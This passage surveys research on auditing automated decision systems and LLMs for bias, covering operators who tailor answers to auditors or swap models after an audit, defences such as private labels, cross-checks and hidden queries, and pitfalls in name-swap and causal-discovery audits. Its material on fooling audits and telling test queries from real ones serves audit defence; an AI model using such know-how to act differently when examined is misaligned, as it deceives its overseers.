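*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies whether choosing queries carefully can limit an operator's ability to manipulate an audit. It considers a milder threat, in which the operator answers honestly during the audit but may switch to another model later. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could send them again. The auditor knows what class of model the operator uses, such as decision trees, and wants to know how much the gap could change after a switch.

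The answer depends on how flexible the class is. If it includes a model for every possible pattern of answers, the answer about one applicant reveals nothing about any other. The gap between two models that both fit the audit can then differ by as much as

2 − (share of group 1 in the audit + share of group 2 in the audit)

Without an audit, this range is 2, or 200 percentage points, because one model could approve only men and another only women. If the auditor queries 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the range is still 180 points. The range is the same whichever 10% the auditor picks, so no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling. The paper extends this conclusion to models that can memorise any training set up to a certain size and still make good predictions about other cases, as many large models can.

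Godinot and colleagues also tested 500 configurations of four kinds of model on data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. Each audit covered a random 10% of the data. On the income data, simple linear models left the operator little room to change the gap after the audit. The most flexible models left room to change it by almost the full 200 points, both on the income data and on the much smaller student data.

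This result concerns only what the auditor can guarantee about the gap after a switch. A random sample still measures the present system's gap well, and a halving search still finds a field that affects its decisions. An auditor who knows that the operator uses a linear model can sometimes remedy this by choosing queries that rule out most alternatives. For flexible models, Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

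Choosing queries carefully does not protect against answers tailored to the audit either, if the auditor has nothing to compare them with. The proposed defences therefore provide a basis for comparison or hide which queries belong to the audit.

### Knowing which answers to expect

An auditor often has some idea of what the right answers are. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, suppose that the auditor has a private set of cases with correct labels. For a bank, these could be past borrowers and whether they repaid. The auditor sends the cases to the system and counts the answers that disagree with the labels. Even an honest operator's system makes mistakes, so the auditor sets a threshold, such as the error rate of the best known models for the task. If the answers show no gap between groups but contain too many errors, the auditor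 suspects that the operator has tailored them.

The labels must stay private because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, an operator that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore doesn't prevent this manipulation. The method also fails if the correct labels have no gap between groups, because an operator can then remove a gap from its answers without moving them away from the labels.

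The experiments used two datasets. In one, models used 2018 census records to predict whether people in Minnesota had a job, and the auditor compared racial groups. In the other, models used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling, and the auditor compared men and women. The simulated operator could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap that the operator could hide fell to zero for smiling, but not in the other three settings they show. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict threshold.

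This defence needs no cooperation from the operator, only ordinary queries and private data. But it assumes that an honest system mostly agrees with the labels. A bank that changed its rule for all customers to close the gap might disagree with the labels as often as a bank that altered only its answers to the auditor. The auditor could then accuse the reformed bank of cheating.

### A second source of answers

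The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing answers from the operator's audit interface with answers from a source the operator can't tailor to the auditor, such as the public website, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. The regulator could send applications through the bank's audit interface and then submit some of them through the online form. During the 2024 European elections, researchers making a similar comparison found discrepancies between TikTok's official interface for researchers and what its users saw, though such discrepancies need not be deliberate.

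If both sources accept the same inputs and should always agree, a single mismatch shows tampering. Usually, though, the sources differ. For example, a recruitment system's audit interface may have a field for gender, while its public site takes only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from the first name, but wrong guesses will produce mismatches even if the operator is honest. The auditor therefore has to test whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain.

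Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this with a model trained on the Adult census data. Women's success rate was 24% of men's, and the simulated operator altered enough answers on the audit interface to reach the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. The auditor guessed gender from the last letter of French first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 of its 750 queries used as cross-checks, the auditor detected the tampering 70% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With about 340 cross-checks, it detected the tampering 100% of the time but had fewer queries left to measure the gap itself. The researchers report the same pattern for race in the COMPAS data.

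The 70% is lower than their formula suggests. If the operator alters a share γ of the answers and the auditor's guesses are right with probability p, the expected share of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

For an honest operator this is 5.8%, or about seven of the 127. At the simulation's 32% tampering rate, it rises to 34%, or about 43 of the 127, which the auditor should notice nearly every time. One possible explanation is that the 32% refers to only one group's answers, so the tampered share of all answers was smaller.

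The auditor must also get the expected rate of mismatches from an independent source, such as a census. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the operator can influence this rate, tampering becomes undetectable again, because the auditor may mistake it for ordinary error. The public website must also be unable to identify the auditor.

An auditor who can get honest answers from a public source still has reason to use the audit interface, because the public source is often slower to query and lacks information the auditor needs, such as applicants' gender. The public source may be good enough for checking a hundred answers but not for measuring the gap.

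### Checked queries

An auditor who already knows how the system answers some queries can mix them into the audit. If one of these answers comes back different, the auditor has caught the operator. Godinot and colleagues (2026) give the probability of catching it at least once as

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where

- n is the number of queries in the audit,
- m is the number of answers the operator alters,
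- k is the number of checked queries,
- q is the probability that a checked query is active, meaning that the operator doesn't recognise it as a check.

An active check examines an altered answer with probability m/n, so each check exposes the operator with probability qm/n. The operator goes undetected only if none of the k checks exposes it.

In the earlier example, the bank had to alter 20 of 400 answers, so m/n is 5%. With 50 active checks (q = 1), the probability of detection is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the bank recognises one check in five, q is 0.8 and the probability is 87%. If an operator needs to alter only two answers, 50 active checks with q = 1 would detect it only 22% of the time.

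The auditor has to know which outputs the system gives ordinary users, which are not always correct. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting them from the operator's public interface or from crowdsourced labels. Crowdsourcing works only if the system is nearly always right. Their model for the COMPAS data was right 66% of the time, so an honest operator would have failed about a third of the checks if the auditor had used correct labels.

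### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

A regulator may be able to stop the operator from finding out which answers count. Godinot and colleagues designed a protocol for this that uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in a database without revealing which entry it is. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the operator agree on a large set of candidate queries.
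2. The operator answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the answers. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but the operator can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random subset, and the operator doesn't learn which ones.

The operator can no longer adjust its answers to the sample the auditor will use. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gigabyte one.

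Godinot and colleagues estimated the benefit on three datasets, the third of which, HateDay, contains posts from Twitter. They assumed that the operator wants to hide half of its gap. These are the detection rates with 50 checked queries:

| Dataset and attribute | Gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
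| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The rates are calculated from the formula for checked queries, with q at 0.8, not measured in actual attempts to catch an operator. The rate for HateDay is so low because the gap is small and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the data, so the operator needs to alter very few answers.

The improvement also depends on how cautious the operator is. The operator can't predict the gap in a random sample exactly, so it needs a margin of safety to be confident of passing. Judging by the numbers, in all seven settings that Godinot and colleagues tested, the operator removed its whole gap from the candidate set, compared with half in the ordinary audit. This doubles the share of altered answers, which is why the detection rates roughly double. An operator that accepted a higher risk of failing would alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

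The protocol doesn't require access to the model, but the regulator must be able to impose the protocol on the operator. The candidate queries must also resemble the cases the system handles in practice. Otherwise, the operator could pass the audit and still treat its customers unfairly.

An auditor without such powers can try to make the queries look like ordinary traffic. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for groups of auditors, such as hospitals, employers and charities, who each have some real cases. Each auditor sends its own cases to the system and shares only four numbers with the others: how many people it asked about from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these numbers gives the overall gap without revealing anyone's records. The auditors need the total because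 their separate results can differ widely. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose cases differed greatly, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 181 points.

When auditors pool their results, any who secretly work for the operator can distort the audit by reporting false numbers. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a language model with a gap of 23 points appear fair. The proposed defence, Auditopus, collects the numbers in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose latest numbers don't fit their own earlier ones. Honest auditors draw on the same set of cases in every round, so their numbers should stay fairly consistent.

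Biswas and colleagues tested Auditopus with two datasets and two language models. It reduced the average error in the estimated gap by up to 78%. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no model with a large or moderate gap passed as fair. Models whose gaps were only slightly too large were harder to detect. The simulated dishonest auditors changed their reports from round to round, so the defence may work less well against dishonest auditors who behave differently.

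Each participant needs only ordinary query access and its own cases. But Biswas and colleagues assume without testing that the operator can't tell the auditors' queries from those of other users. Even if the operator can't, the model might still distinguish test queries from ordinary ones.

### What would settle the dispute

In the experiments on tailored answers, the researchers programmed both the cheating and the defence against it. A more convincing test would use real systems. A regulator could arrange for some lenders to tailor their answers and others to answer honestly, without telling the auditors which were which. Some auditors would have query access and a second source of answers, and others would have white-box access. If both groups caught about the same share of the cheating lenders, with similar numbers of false alarms, tailoring would no longer be a good reason to insist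 on white-box access. The regulator could test the claim about rare failures the same way, by planting backdoors in some systems. If Casper and colleagues are right, the auditors with white-box access would probably find many more of the backdoors.

Inspectors with white-box access would still need the second source, because an operator could show them one model and use another for its customers. They would need to compare the inspected model's answers with those that customers get.

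Legislators would have to decide whether an audit must explain the problems it finds, as Casper and colleagues want, or only detect them, as mathbabe argues, because no experiment can settle the question. They could also decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur point out that if the law presumes a system is compliant until an auditor proves otherwise, the operator has no incentive to provide evidence. If the law presumed the opposite, a bank would have to convince the auditor that its system was fair, which would give it a reason to offer a second source of answers or let inspectors see the model.

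## Whether the auditor's interventions are independent and change one thing at a time

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a system's accurate outputs if an edit changes more than the auditor intended. Suppose the bank's form also asks for a name, and the system approves an application from Emily but refuses an otherwise identical one from Lakisha. This shows that the name changed the decision, but the auditor has to know what else the name conveyed before concluding that race did.

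James Woodward, the philosopher whose idea of explanation Sani and colleagues use, helped to work out what a change must be like to count as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions, which reduce to three for an audit:

1. The intervention alone determines the variable's value.
2. The intervention is independent of everything else that affects the output.
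3. The intervention affects the output only through that variable.

The third condition is why drug trials use placebos. Taking a pill can make patients feel better even if the drug does nothing, so researchers give everyone a pill.

A form field meets all three conditions if the audit question is about the field itself, because the auditor can set its value at random without changing the other fields.

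Image edits are less reliable. Lightening the skin of a hand in a photograph also changes its contrast with the background, and a classifier may respond to the contrast, which violates the third condition. The classifier may also not detect a subtle edit, in which case the auditor hasn't set the feature. If the auditor edits only the pictures that are easy to edit and compares them with the rest, this violates the second condition, because easy pictures may differ in other ways.

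A rewritten CV has the same problems, and more if a language model rewrites it. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) swapped the names on CVs and had four models write nearly a million summaries. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes. An auditor who used such a model to prepare the test CVs could introduce a difference in tone that the audit then picks up.

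*RATE* (2024) describes a correction for the unintended changes that rewriting introduces, designed for the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. A language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the two rewritten versions with each other instead of with the original, which cancels the changes that every rewrite makes. It would not help with a rewriting tool that makes women's CVs warmer and men's more assertive, because those changes differ by gender.

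### What a name conveys

Most audits that edit names follow a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with White-associated names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-associated names.

Swapping names to change perceived race can also change perceived class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 US respondents about 1,000 names. On average, respondents guessed that people with Black- or Hispanic-associated names had less education and lower incomes. Telling respondents a person's degree did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black- and White-associated names, though an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. *Signaling race, ethnicity, and gender with names* (2023) found that other perceived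 traits vary widely even among first names associated with the same race and gender.

In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola use an audit with many aliases to defend names as a signal of race. Crabtree and colleagues report that Butler and Homola found class signals did not influence the people tested. This could be true even if people associate names with class, since they may not act on the association.

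Language models also seem to associate surnames with status without relying on that association in decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models on Chilean surnames, with 1,032 prompts each. When the models had to guess a person's school or university, seven chose prestigious institutions significantly more often for elite surnames than for common ones, by 7 to 62 percentage points. But the surnames hardly affected how the models scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, the effect was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. Results for the other three were less precise and showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

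One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored the same applications lower when they included a surname. The drop was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared only elite surnames with no surname would have concluded that the model penalises the elite.

### Three audits that edit names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, created 24,024 pairs of candidates for 6,006 real US job postings. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Fourteen models decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-associated names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-associated names, and nine significantly favoured Black-associated ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. (Two of the nine results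 do not survive a correction for the number of models tested.)

This design may not fully meet the third condition, because the names may also have conveyed class. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points amounts to a difference of only about 720 pairs, so it must have favored the candidate with the White-associated name in roughly 1,460 pairs, even though the overall gap ran the other way. Perhaps many candidates were borderline, and almost any change to the text could change the model's answer. Swapping one White-associated name for another would show how often that happens, but the design doesn't include such swaps.

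*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) included comparisons between names from the same group. The researchers took 12 applications each for hiring, lending and medical triage, put 40 different names on each application, and sent 40,726 requests to five models. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than White-associated names on a five-point scale, and callback rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points.

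Vohra and Ravikiran tested what their audit could detect by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions at 0.48 and one of 0.10 at 0.08. The second estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the audit could miss small gaps.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a violation of the second condition in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, a gap of 0.32 points against Black-associated names seemed to appear. But in that part of the data, the groups had different applications. The applications with Black-associated names had averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points. Random assignment would normally prevent this, but any subset of the data needs its own check.

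In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions from four models in the same three areas. Each application came in six versions, with names that signalled three ethnic groups and two genders. Scores differed by group in four sets of hiring results, and names associated with White men scored lowest in all four. The effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated calls. When the researchers tested how the names were perceived, the intended race was almost always recognised, but perceived class varied with race. They therefore attribute any difference to everything the name conveys, not to race alone.

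Evidence that an applicant's name affects the decision may be enough for some legal purposes. A bank that refuses people called Lakisha because its system treats the name as a sign of poverty still has a problem with race. But the auditor can't tell from this evidence how the system would treat a Black applicant called Emily.

### Filling in the background

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) explains why random assignment doesn't solve this problem. If a survey describes a country as a democracy, respondents become more likely to think it is in Europe. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in answers to the description, but not specifically to respondents' beliefs about democracy.

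They tested three remedies. Asking respondents to think about the question in the abstract did not work. Stating the background details worked for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. Telling respondents a story in which chance decides the attribute, such as whether a country becomes a democracy, tended to help with all background beliefs but raised other problems.

In a loan audit, the second remedy means giving every applicant a full financial history, as the credit prompt in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) does. Every applicant earns $50,000 and has a credit score of 680 and $5,000 in savings, and the prompt explicitly lists their race, gender, age and education.

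*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compares mortgage prompts that give only a credit score with prompts that give more detail. The differences in interest rates between applicants labelled Black and White were generally smaller with the more detailed prompts. The models may have been guessing the missing details from race, but a label may also have less effect in a longer prompt.

### Using several edits for the same feature

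An auditor can also signal the same feature in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through first names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They tested three models with 14.8 million prompts in which users ask for advice about health, salaries or the law.

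The type of signal affected the answers more than the user's race did. Changes in the answers were almost the same for Black and White users when the signal type was the same (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar within one group when the signal types differed (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced significantly opposite results about which race the model favoured. An auditor who used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about a third of the time.

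The results for names alone were very consistent, even across lists with few names in common, so using more names doesn't protect against a problem that all names share. The auditor needs signals with different side effects, and should report each signal's result instead of averaging them.

A second edit can sometimes isolate the side effect of the first. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added payments from people with non-English names to bank statements. The agents tended strongly to classify these payments as foreign. Writing the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names in Latin letters reduced the bias to about the level for Spanish and French names, so the script accounted for part of the bias.

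*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that choices such as prompt format and model settings can alone change a model's accuracy by up to 70%. It proposes varying them in combination to separate their effects.

### Inputs that never occur

An edit can change exactly one feature and still produce an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, use the example of a lender whose younger applicants have low incomes and whose older ones have high incomes. Suppose every applicant fits this pattern and the two groups are the same size. One model approves people with high incomes, and another approves older people. The two models agree about every real applicant, but redrawing age at random changes none of the first model's decisions and half of the second's.

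To tell the models apart, the auditor has to query them about young people with high incomes or older people with low ones. Neither model's training data included such people, so it did not determine how the model should treat them.

Sen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a set of inputs that makes up at most a share ε of real cases, and suppose that redrawing a feature moves a share γ of cases into the set from outside. Then for any model there is another that

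- gives the same answer on all but at most ε of real cases, and
- changes at least γ/2 of its decisions when the feature is redrawn.

In the lender example, ε is zero and γ is one half. A model that ignores age therefore has a counterpart that makes the same decisions as the original for all real applicants but changes at least a quarter of its decisions when age is redrawn. By the theorem's converse, a model in which a feature has very large influence has a counterpart in which that feature has less. Training a model to be accurate on real cases does not determine which version the lender gets.

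The auditor's result is still correct for the model the auditor queried. But if age affects that model's decisions only for combinations of inputs that never occur, the auditor learns little about how the lender treats its customers. The result could also change if the lender retrained the model on the same data.

Sen and colleagues propose a remedy for the operator to carry out. An expert picks a feature whose influence looks suspicious, someone labels unusual cases in which that feature varies, and the operator retrains the model with these cases included. They prove that if two models disagree on at most a fraction ε₁ of real cases and ε₂ of edited ones, the feature's influence in the two models differs by at most ε₁ + ε₂. In their experiments, a second model supplied the labels, and retraining brought the influences closer to that model's without reducing accuracy on ordinary cases.

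An auditor who can only query a system can still start from real applications and change them only to values that occur among similar people. Randomly generated profiles are more likely to combine values that rarely occur together. The mortgage audit in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses 1,500 pairs of prompts with Black- and White-associated names, incomes from $40,000 to $150,000, and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. If the researchers drew incomes and loans independently, some applicants earning $40,000 asked for close to $1 million. A model would probably refuse these applicants whatever their names, which would make the measured effect of the name smaller.

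In the lender example, an auditor can't separate the effects of age and income using only realistic queries. Separating them requires unusual combinations of the two, and the auditor should report those results separately.

### When one query affects another

Suppose an auditor sends a bank pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, and the bank guards against fraud by refusing any second application from the same address within a month. If the auditor always sent the man's application first, the bank would refuse every woman. Randomising the order would, on average, spread the extra refusals equally between men and women and remove the false gap. But many pairs would still get different decisions, and an auditor who counted them would wrongly conclude that gender often matters. To avoid this, the auditor could use a different address for each application, or send only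 one randomly chosen version from each pair.

In a chat with a language model, earlier queries are part of the input. Tonneau and colleagues placed old conversations before the user's question, including one about converting a Cadillac to electric power. These conversations affected the models' advice, even though the models identified fewer than 2% of the Black users as Black. If an auditor asks about two applicants in the same chat, the first query may similarly affect the answer to the second. Starting a new session for every query prevents this, unless the system remembers users between sessions.

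Candidates in the same prompt can affect one another too. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, which was at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. They had placed each racial group in each position equally often, so the order effect did not distort the comparison between groups. Listing identical applications side by side also tends to reveal that the query is a test.

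When the auditor can't prevent interference, as with the browsers that affected one another's ads, random assignment and a permutation test still guard against false positives.

### Matched control edits

A control edit alters the input in the same way as the real edit but leaves the feature of interest unchanged. If both edits have the same effect, the feature probably isn't responsible. *I-SAFE* (Tarantino, Auricchio and Giudici, 2026) defines a matched pair of edits for black-box systems as two edits that follow the same rule, change the same number of components, and differ only in which components they change.

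Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, tried this on three models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. Drugs normally bind in a part of the protein called the pocket. They altered some of the amino acids in the pocket, then altered the same number elsewhere, and compared the changes in each model's output. A score above 0.5 means the pocket edits typically had the larger effect.

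| Model | Accuracy (AUROC) | Score | Score when masking | Score when substituting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

The models have similar AUROCs, meaning they are about equally likely to rank a random binding pair above a random non-binding one. But only TAPB responded more to the pocket than to the rest of the protein, and even this depended on the edit. Its score on this comparison was above 0.5 when the researchers replaced amino acids with similar ones, but below 0.5 when they masked them.

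The controls also had a flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. The pocket edits were close together, while the control edits were scattered along the protein. Scattered edits may disrupt a model's input more, which would lower all the scores. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with 0.5.

For a CV, the simplest control is to swap two names that are from the same ethnic group and about equally common. This shows how many decisions flip just because the name changed. It doesn't separate race from class, which would require swapping two White-associated names that people associate with different classes.

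Both sides of the comparison must also have the same number of versions. Morla and colleagues first compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times that of two, so a system with no disparity would produce a ratio near 2.25.

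### Evidence that an edit is clean

An auditor can never list everything an edit might convey, so no test can prove that it conveys only the intended feature. But the auditor can check whether the system detected that feature. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 correctly identified 99% of users explicitly labelled as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with Black-associated names. If an audit that uses names finds no effect, the model may not have inferred race from the names.

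Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which check whether the edit also changed beliefs it should not have changed. If the edit changes the name on a loan application, these could be beliefs about the applicant's education or wealth. The auditor can measure properties of the text, such as its length and reading level, directly. OLMo-2, one of the models Tonneau and colleagues studied, never inferred from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. Judging by the model's stated inferences, the dialect must have affected its answers through something other than inferred race.

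A failed placebo test doesn't prove that the side effect influenced the decision, so the auditor has to test the side effect separately, for example by changing the applicant's apparent class while keeping the ethnicity the same. Across Abdullah X's eight models, the strength of the link between surname and status did not reliably predict the effect on decisions (correlation 0.20, p = 0.63).

The most convincing evidence would come from several edits with different weaknesses. Suppose an applicant's score falls when the auditor uses a typically Black name, labels the applicant as Black, or adds membership of a Black students' association, but not when the auditor swaps names within a racial group or adds a different student association. Class might explain the effect of the name, and the unusual wording of the prompt might explain the effect of the label, but race would be the simplest explanation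 for all three.

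## Hidden common causes and misleading independence tests

An auditor who has only a log of past decisions can't change the inputs and has to consider causes that the log leaves out. This problem doesn't arise for formal inputs that the auditor sets at random.

Hidden confounders become a problem again when an audit uses recorded decisions. The bank's log, for example, showed a 50-point difference between branches even though the branch had no effect. The same problem arises when an audit studies features that people recognise, such as a collapsed lung in an X-ray, because the classifier may respond to another symptom of the same illness.

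If a system looks up data about the applicant, hidden common causes can return even when the auditor sends the queries. Suppose a bank uses the name and address on the form to fetch a credit file, and the auditor recruits volunteers who apply with their true details. A period of unemployment lowers a person's income and damages their credit file, so comparing volunteers would exaggerate the effect of the income field. Randomly changing the income on each volunteer's form solves this, because the file stays the same. Changing the address is riskier, since the bank may then fetch the wrong file or none. Invented applicants have no file, so they only show how the bank treats people without a credit history.

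### Three rules that independence tests miss

Independence tests can mislead even without a hidden confounder if faithfulness fails. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) note that this can happen through effects that cancel, exclusive-or relations, and variables that determine one another. All three could easily occur in automated decisions.

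**Cancelling effects.** Suppose a lender's score is 2A − B, where A is income and B is debt. Applicants tend to borrow twice their income, so B = 2A + noise. Then

score = 2A − (2A + noise) = −noise

High earners gain points for their income (A) but lose as many, on average, for their debt (B), so income and score are unrelated in the log. But if the auditor raises income by 1 on a form and leaves debt unchanged, the score rises by 2.

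The PC algorithm would delete the link between income and score. Debt would still be linked to both, so FCI would treat it as a collider. Given that the score causes none of the inputs, FCI would then return debt ↔ score, which means that debt doesn't cause the score either. The same reasoning correctly ruled out triangles in the shapes simulation, but here it is wrong about both income and debt. Marx and colleagues explain that the independences can't reveal such a mistake, because they fit the graph income → debt ← score equally well. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives a similar example and calls such cases very rare.

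Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) point out in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that a researcher who knows the order of three variables can avoid the problem of cancellation by testing each link while holding the other earlier variable fixed. Among applicants with the same debt, those with higher incomes do get higher scores. This test works on a log only if the log contains every relevant input. An auditor can settle the matter without such a log by submitting two queries that differ only in income.

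Suppose a fraud filter flags an order if the card and the delivery address come from different countries. With only two countries, this rule is an exclusive-or. Suppose also that each country supplies half the cards and half the addresses, and that the card's country is independent of the address's. The filter then flags 50% of orders whatever the card's country, and 50% whatever the address's. The PC algorithm first tests each pair of variables without holding any others fixed, so it finds all three pairs independent and returns a graph with no links.

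A test of all three variables together would detect the dependence. Marx and colleagues show that such a test wouldn't identify which variable is the effect, but the auditor already knows the effect is the flag.

A randomised experiment can miss this rule too. If the auditor chooses both countries by fair coin toss, the flag rate is 50% for each card country and each address country. Comparing pairs of orders that differ only in the card's country works better, because changing that country always reverses the result, and four queries cover every combination. The auditor could also choose the countries with uneven odds. If 70% of the addresses were in one country, the flag rates for the two card countries would be 30% and 70%.

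Queries can miss an effect if the system makes its own random choices. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which admission is the exclusive-or of the applicant's sex, the department and a fair coin. Changing the sex reverses the decision for any toss, yet every applicant has a 50% chance of admission. No number of queries would reveal the effect unless the auditor could repeat the same toss.

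Independence tests can mislead an auditor when logged variables determine one another. Suppose a log records age and date of birth, and the lender's system uses only age. Once the auditor fixes the date of birth, age is fixed too and can't help predict the decision. Date of birth doesn't help once age is fixed, because the system doesn't use it. The PC algorithm therefore deletes the links from both variables to the decision, which suggests that the lender ignores age. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the general version of this example.

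Near-duplicate variables can cause similar trouble. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) mentions neighbouring points on a climate grid, whose values are almost indistinguishable. Li, Dai and colleagues, in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, find that methods which score whole graphs by their fit to the data can work where methods based on independence tests have difficulty.

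To separate the effects of the two fields, the auditor can submit a form with an age of 30 and a date of birth that makes the applicant 60. If the website rejects it, the auditor can change both fields together. That shows whether the lender uses age in some form, which is probably enough for a discrimination audit.

### Why real systems may break faithfulness by design

The developers of a decision system choose the strengths of the effects, or choose what the training process optimises, so exact cancellation need not be a coincidence. If they train a model to approve men and women at equal rates, they are training it to make the effects of gender on approval cancel. The usual defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation has probability zero, assumes that the strengths are random.

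Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the overall outcomes are equal. The bank from the loan example would do this if it equalised its approval rates by accepting two thirds of the women its rule now refuses. Outside postcode A, it would then approve 83% of women and 50% of men. Because the overall approval rates would be equal, FCI would delete the link between gender and the decision and miss the new use of gender. It would then also mark postcode ↔ decision, which wrongly implies that the postcode isn't a cause.

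The other two failures also arise naturally from software design. Fraud checks look for entries that don't match, and developers often store a calculated value alongside its inputs, such as a debt-to-income ratio next to debt and income. An auditor should therefore check whether faithfulness holds for a deployed system before assuming it.

### The limits of statistical tests

Near-cancellation is a problem too, because a finite sample can't distinguish a very weak dependence from none. Uhler and colleagues measured how common this is. They generated random causal graphs with linear effects, drew each effect's strength evenly between −1 and 1, and looked for the weakest real dependence in each graph, with any set of other variables held fixed. These are the results for graphs of ten variables, each linked to two others on average:

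| Threshold for a weak correlation | Graphs with at least one real dependence below it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all |
| 0.01 | About 90% |
| 0.001 | About 70% |

Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero takes roughly 10,000 records, and 0.001 takes about a million. Even with a million records, most of these graphs contained a dependence that a test could easily miss. PC doesn't run every possible test, but counting just the tests relevant to its links reduced the proportions only slightly. Making all the effects stronger helped a great deal when there was only one route between any two variables, but hardly at all when there were many parallel routes, which leave more room for cancellation. A system with dozens of inputs that all correlate with gender probably resembles the graphs with many parallel routes.

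Conditional independence is also hard to test for a more basic reason, which *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves for tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If such a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random.

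In the example of the bank that hid gender in the last digit of a salary, the exact salary determines gender, so gender and the decision are independent given that salary. But a test has to group similar salaries together, and within a group gender and the decision would look dependent. With a continuous variable, the information could be in any decimal place, so no sample is large enough to rule out its presence.

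The theorem doesn't apply if Z takes only a few values, because the auditor can test for independence at each value separately. It also doesn't apply if the auditor knows how X is distributed given Z. An auditor who fills in the gender field by tossing a coin knows that distribution exactly, which is another advantage of chosen queries over logs.

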